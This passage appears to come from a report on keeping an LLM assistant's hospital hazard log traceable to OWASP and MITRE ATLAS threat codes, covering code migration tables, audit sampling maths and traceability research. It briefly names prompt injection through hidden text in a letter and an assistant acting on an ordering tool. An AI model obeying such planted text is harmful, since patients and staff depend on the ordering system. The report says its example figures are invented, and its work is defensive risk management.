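|---|---|---|---|
| R-01 | 4, 2 | LLM01:2026; AML.T0051.001; AML.T0099 | New cause |
| R-02 | 4, 3 | LLM03:2026; AML.T0053 | New cause, rating and control |
| R-03 | 5, 1 | AML.T0051.001 | Citation only |
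| R-04 | 3, 2 | LLM01:2026 | Citation only |
| R-05 | 3, 2 | LLM01:2026; AML.T0053; AML.T0077 | New cause and control |
| R-06 | 4, 2 | LLM10:2026 | Citation only |
| R-07 | 4, 1 | LLM10:2026 | Citation only |
| R-08 | 4, 2 | LLM03:2026 | Citation only |
| R-09 | 4, 3 | LLM07:2026 | Citation only |
| R-10 | 3, 1 | LLM10:2023 (withdrawn); AML.T0025 | Citations only |
| R-11 | 2, 1 | AML.T0024.002 | Citation only |
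| R-12 | 4, 1 | AML.T0115.000; AML.T0115.001; AML.T0074 | New cause and controls |
| R-13 | 4, 2 | AML.T0070; LLM09:2026 | New record |

R-10 keeps its 2023 code, and the team adds AML.T0025, which covers attackers taking AI artifacts by conventional means. That entry was already in the 2024 data, so it would have been a good choice from the start.

Of the 16 original citations, eight keep their number or code in a newer release, seven get a new number or code, and one has no successor. The team also adds six citations, which brings the total in use to 22. The log keeps the 15 superseded citations with their end dates. In eight of the 12 old records, only the citations change. Three have new controls, and one of those also has a new rating.

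| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Recovering the releases and saving copies | 2.0 |
| Comparing the 11 distinct entries cited, at 15 minutes each | 2.75 |
| Ten reviews, at 30 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Extra engineering work on R-02 and R-12 | 7.0 |
| Writing the new citations | 2.0 |
| Screening three entries and writing R-13 | 2.25 |
| **Total** | **21.0** |

The migration is still unfinished after 21 hours because the team has screened only a few of the new entries. Reading all 56 of the newer techniques at five minutes each would take 4 hours and 40 minutes, not counting sub-techniques or any investigation the reading prompts.

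### What would hold for another log

These code changes also affect logs outside this hospital. In any log that follows the 2023 OWASP edition, a bare LLM02, LLM07, LLM08, LLM09 or LLM10 has a different subject in the 2026 edition, while LLM01 still means Prompt Injection. Any citation of AML.T0019 or AML.T0058 fails in ATLAS 2026.07. Any 2024 citation of AML.T0053 refers to a version without two passages now in the entry. If AML.T0058 appears in a record dated before October 2024, someone probably added it later.

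The proportion of wrong subjects depends on the mix of codes. This log has six wrong subjects out of nine because it cites LLM01 (prompt injection) three times. A log that cited each of the ten 2023 entries once would have nine wrong subjects out of ten, and one that cited only LLM01 would have none. The successor for LLM07 depends on the reason given in each record, as R-02 and R-06 show.

The ratings, controls, hours and faults in this example are invented. Clerks have access to the ordering tool and the guideline folder is left open so that reviewers would have problems to find. The one changed rating in 12 records is therefore not an estimate of how often a real migration would change a rating. A hospital whose assistant had no tools could work through the same 16 codes without changing any controls.

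## How to check that a log is still traceable, and whether the effort pays

An assessor with the log and one working day can check whether its citations still lead to the right place, but can't repeat the team's analysis. In other safety work, such links are often faulty. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration and found nine widespread traceability problems, which made it harder for reviewers to judge the products' safety in good time. According to Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, such as missing links, redundant links and links whose rationale was very hard to understand.

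A script can find missing links in seconds, but someone has to read the citations to notice a link that makes no sense. The assessor could therefore spend an hour on automated checks, about five hours reading citations, and the rest of the day questioning the team.

### Checks for a script

The assessor needs the log as a table and a copy of each release it cites, preferably downloaded again and compared with the team's stored copy. For the OWASP list, someone first has to type the 30 titles from the three editions into a table.

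| Check | What the script does | Likely cause of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Lists citations whose release is blank or "unknown" | A bare identifier from an old record |
| Identifier absent | Looks up each code in its stated release | A misprint, or a code that someone added after the record's date |
| Title doesn't match | Compares the log's title with the one in the stated release | A code copied from a mislabelled web page |
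| Suspect link overdue | Counts the days since the publisher's release and compares them with the review deadline | A review that nobody finished |
| New entry never screened | Lists entries in the newest release that have no screening decision | A new attack that nobody considered |

All 16 citations in the second hospital's 2024 log would have failed the first check. If the maintainer had then used each record's date to pin its ATLAS codes to a version, the second check would have caught AML.T0058, which MITRE hadn't published by March 2024. The third check would catch "LLM06:2026, Excessive Agency", because LLM06 is Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition.

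The title check has to use the pinned release. A correct 2024 citation of AML.T0053 would fail against the newest file because MITRE has since renamed the entry. The script also has to put the parent technique's title before each sub-technique's title, because the ATLAS file has only "Indirect" where the log has "LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect".

If the fourth check finds nothing overdue, the team may have finished its reviews or may never have marked any links as suspect. To tell these apart, the script can compare each pinned entry with the newest release and look for a mark or a comparison note wherever the text differs.

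Some of these errors are preventable. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes building requirement identifiers into a program's type system so that the links between requirements and code can't become outdated unnoticed. A hazard log tool could do something similar by rejecting any threat code that isn't in the stated catalogue release.

### Whether the cited entry supports the record

If record H-07 cited AML.T0051.000 (Direct) instead of AML.T0051.001 (Indirect), the citation would pass every automated check, because the code exists, the title matches and no review is overdue. It would still be wrong, because the direct form covers an attacker who types instructions to the model as a user, and H-07 is about text hidden in a letter.

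A reader can catch this by opening the pinned text and checking whether it covers the cause in the record and whether the stated reason for the citation is true of this system. If the citation only marks where an idea came from, the entry only has to be a plausible source of the idea. Five minutes per citation is a reasonable allowance, though a claim about how the ordering system works may take longer to confirm.

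The assessor should decide what counts as an error before reading anything. Under *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the US housing department (HUD), auditors should define the population, the individual item to be sampled from it, and what counts as an exception. In a hazard log, the item should be one citation in one record, because the same code can suit one record and not another. The assessor also needs a rule for entries that partly support a record, or they will be tempted to settle those cases by looking at the error total.

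HUD also tells auditors to check that the population is complete. A sample of citations cannot include records that have no code, so the assessor has to check those records separately.

### How many citations to read

An assessor who checks 59 randomly chosen citations from a large log and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the log's citations are wrong. If 5% were wrong, the chance that all 59 were right would be 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.048. The 95% refers to the method, since a log with an error rate of 5% or more would produce an error-free sample of this size less than one time in 20.

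*Statistical Audit Sampling with R* has the general formula:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

Here p is the error rate to rule out and α is the acceptable chance of drawing an error-free sample by luck. With both at 0.05, the result is 58.4, which rounds up to 59 citations. Reading them takes just under five hours. Ruling out an error rate of 1% would take 299 citations and about 25 hours, so one assessor can't do it in a day.

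If the assessor has time to check only a smaller sample and finds no errors, they can still calculate an upper limit on the error rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which is about medical trials, gives this limit as 1 − α^(1/n) for n cases without an event. For 20 citations without an error, the limit is about 14% at α = 0.05.

These formulas assume the log is infinitely large. In a small log, each citation the assessor finds correct leaves noticeably fewer that could be wrong, so the assessor needs a smaller sample, though it makes up a larger share of the log.

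| Citations in the log | Clean sample needed to rule out 5% or more |
|---|---|
| 22 | 17 |
| 60 | 38 |
| 100 | 45 |
| 200 | 51 |
| Very many | 59 |

The second hospital's updated log has 22 citations in use. One wrong citation would give an error rate of 4.5%, below the limit, but it could be the one in R-03, where the severity is 5. Reading all 22 takes less than two hours, so sampling isn't worthwhile. The same is true for logs with up to about 60 citations, which can all be read within the five hours.

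HUD's rule of thumb for small populations is much weaker. It suggests sampling at least 10 items from a population of 50 to 99. In a log with 60 citations, finding no errors in a sample of 10 can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that 14 of the 60 are wrong.

The calculation also depends on how the assessor draws the sample. The assessor should number the citations and choose among them with a random number generator. Picking 20 records and reading all their citations isn't a substitute, because one engineer may have made the same mistake throughout a record. It makes sense to read the citations for the most severe hazards as well, but only the randomly chosen citations should count in the calculation.

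If one of the 59 is wrong, the upper limit rises to about 8%. The assessor can't replace that citation with another, or keep reading until the figure improves. A plan that tolerates one error needs 93 citations from the start. Finding out how the error happened may be more useful. If a conversion script caused it, every other citation of that entry could have the same fault, and a search will find them all.

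Readers also make mistakes. Auditors call this non-sampling risk, which the Australian standard-setter AUASB defines as the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. If the reader misses one in five of the wrong citations, a sample of 59 with no errors found shows only that the rate of wrong citations is below about 6%. A second person could reread some of the sample without seeing the first reader's answers.

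### Reviews in name only

A team can pass the automated checks without reviewing anything, because a script can fill in a release, a title and a comparison date. The edit history may show this, for example if someone changed 200 comparison notes in ten minutes, which leaves three seconds for each.

A bulk edit can be legitimate. If a script added new codes from a mapping table, the assessor should ask for the row that marks the old and new entries as "same", though no such row should exist for OWASP's 2023 codes.

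Sorting the "no change" decisions by their text shows how many are identical. Forty entries that read "Reviewed, not applicable" suggest that someone copied the phrase down the column. But identical wording can be correct, since "no memory between sessions" is a good reason to dismiss several different attacks. Varied wording doesn't prove that anyone did a review, because a language model can reword the same empty sentence for each entry. A better check is to pick a few decisions and ask for the evidence, or to repeat a test, such as giving the assistant a letter that contains a link.

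Coverage claims need a different check. The second hospital's updated log cites five of the ten entries in OWASP's 2026 list, so a script that counted cited entries would report 50% coverage. That figure is wrong in both directions:

- R-12 deals with poisoned data and models but cites only ATLAS, so Data and Model Poisoning looks uncovered even though the team analysed the subject.
- R-02 and R-08 cite Excessive Agency for one fault each, which doesn't show that anyone considered the rest of that entry.

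The team could raise the figure to 100% without analysing anything, by adding five codes to existing records. A credible claim needs a list of all ten entries with a decision and a reason for each, including those the team dismissed.

The assessor can finish by asking the maintainer to trace one change in person. For example, MITRE last modified AML.T0053 on 31 July 2026, so the assessor can ask which records the team opened in response and what it decided. The assessor can then pick a record and ask to see the text the team relied on in 2024. If the log is traceable in both directions, each answer should take a few minutes.

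### Evidence that trace links help

The strongest evidence that traceability is worth the effort comes from software maintenance. In *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance*, Mäder and Egyed (2012) gave 52 people real maintenance tasks on two third-party software projects. Half of the tasks came with trace links. With links, people worked 21% faster on average and produced 60% more correct solutions.

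*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015) reports the experiment with 71 people, who solved 461 tasks, according to the software company itemis. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on programming skill. This time the links made them 24% faster and led to 50% more correct solutions. The 50% is a relative increase, so it could mean 60 correct solutions instead of 40. The 71 people probably include the original 52, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

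Another way to measure the benefit is to count defects. In a 2017 study of 24 medium to large open-source projects, Rempel and Mäder measured how completely the existing links supported each of four development activities and compared this with the defect rate. For three of the four activities, more complete links were associated with significantly fewer defects. Mäder summarises this work alongside the experiment in *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation*.

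That study covers real projects over years, which a laboratory experiment can't do, but nobody assigned the links at random. Careful developers may both record more links and write better code. If so, adding links to a careless team's project would do little to reduce its defect rate.

Briand, Falessi and colleagues (2014), in *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections*, tested a task much closer to the assessor's. Inspectors had to decide whether a design met its safety requirements. Some were given "slices", the parts of the design relevant to each requirement, extracted using trace links. These inspectors needed significantly less effort, made more correct decisions and were more certain of them. The inspectors were master's students, and the researchers had planted the faults. The slices also gave inspectors less to read, so it is unclear how much of the benefit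 came from the links themselves. In a hazard log, the nearest equivalent of a slice is a page that shows the record's cause next to the pinned entry, without the rest of the catalogue.

### Cost and decay

In *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 63 studies from 2000 to 2020. They found that the main benefit of traceability is easier change management and the main burden is creating and maintaining the links. They concluded that the field still needs strong evidence from industry. Mäder and Egyed compared the time saved in their 2012 experiment with the effort of setting up the links, but did not include the effort of keeping them correct afterwards.

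*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a failed investigation at a large telecommunications company. The researchers wanted to learn why the company's testing effort didn't match the quality its customers saw, and for that they needed links between requirements and test cases. They had assumed these links existed, but most didn't. The investigation failed because reconstructing them took a lot of time and usually proved impossible. Fucci and colleagues still don't conclude that every company should maintain full links, because research that recommends them tends to ignore the cost of upkeep.

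Developers often don't create links in the first place. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) found that developers in six open-source projects had linked only about 60% of code changes to the issue that prompted them.

Existing links also become outdated. Rahimi and Cleland-Huang, in their contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), write that link quality can fall dramatically as a system changes, and that outdated links invalidate safety cases. "Invalidate" is too strong if it means that the system has become unsafe, because an outdated link leaves a claim unsupported until someone checks it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023), attribute part of the difficulty to a disconnect between safety analysis and development. The second hospital had this problem when it gave ward clerks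 access to the assistant without telling the people who kept the log.

### How far this applies to hazard logs

None of these studies tested citations of a threat catalogue, and none measured harm to people. The direction of their results probably applies to hazard logs too, because the assessor also has to find the right text and judge whether two things fit together, but the percentages are less likely to apply.

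Even if they did, the time saved might be small. The first hospital's recommended schedule includes 48 hours of reviews a year. If links cut review time by 24%, the same reviews would take about 63 hours without them, so links would save 15 hours. Reading the catalogue changes takes 14 hours a year, so a team that reviewed the same records either way would save only about an hour overall. Links save much more if the alternative is to reread the whole log after every release, but a team without links might not do that.

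The better argument for the effort is that good links help reviewers make fewer mistakes. Developers who misunderstand a program often find out when a test fails, but a hospital that overlooks a cause in H-07 may not find out until someone exploits it. Good links could therefore be worth more in a hazard log than in code, though their value is also harder to measure because mistakes can go unnoticed.

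Links in a hazard log also break differently from links in software. A software link usually breaks because the team changed something, and the team's version history shows the change. A hazard log's link can break when a publisher revises its threat catalogue, which leaves no sign in the hospital's files.

Mäder and Egyed's experiment compared links with no links. *ReqToCode* cites the results as support for the view that outdated links do harm by misleading developers, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no group with wrong links. The harm is still plausible, because an assessor misled by the bare "LLM07" in H-07 may never notice, while one who finds no code will have to ask.
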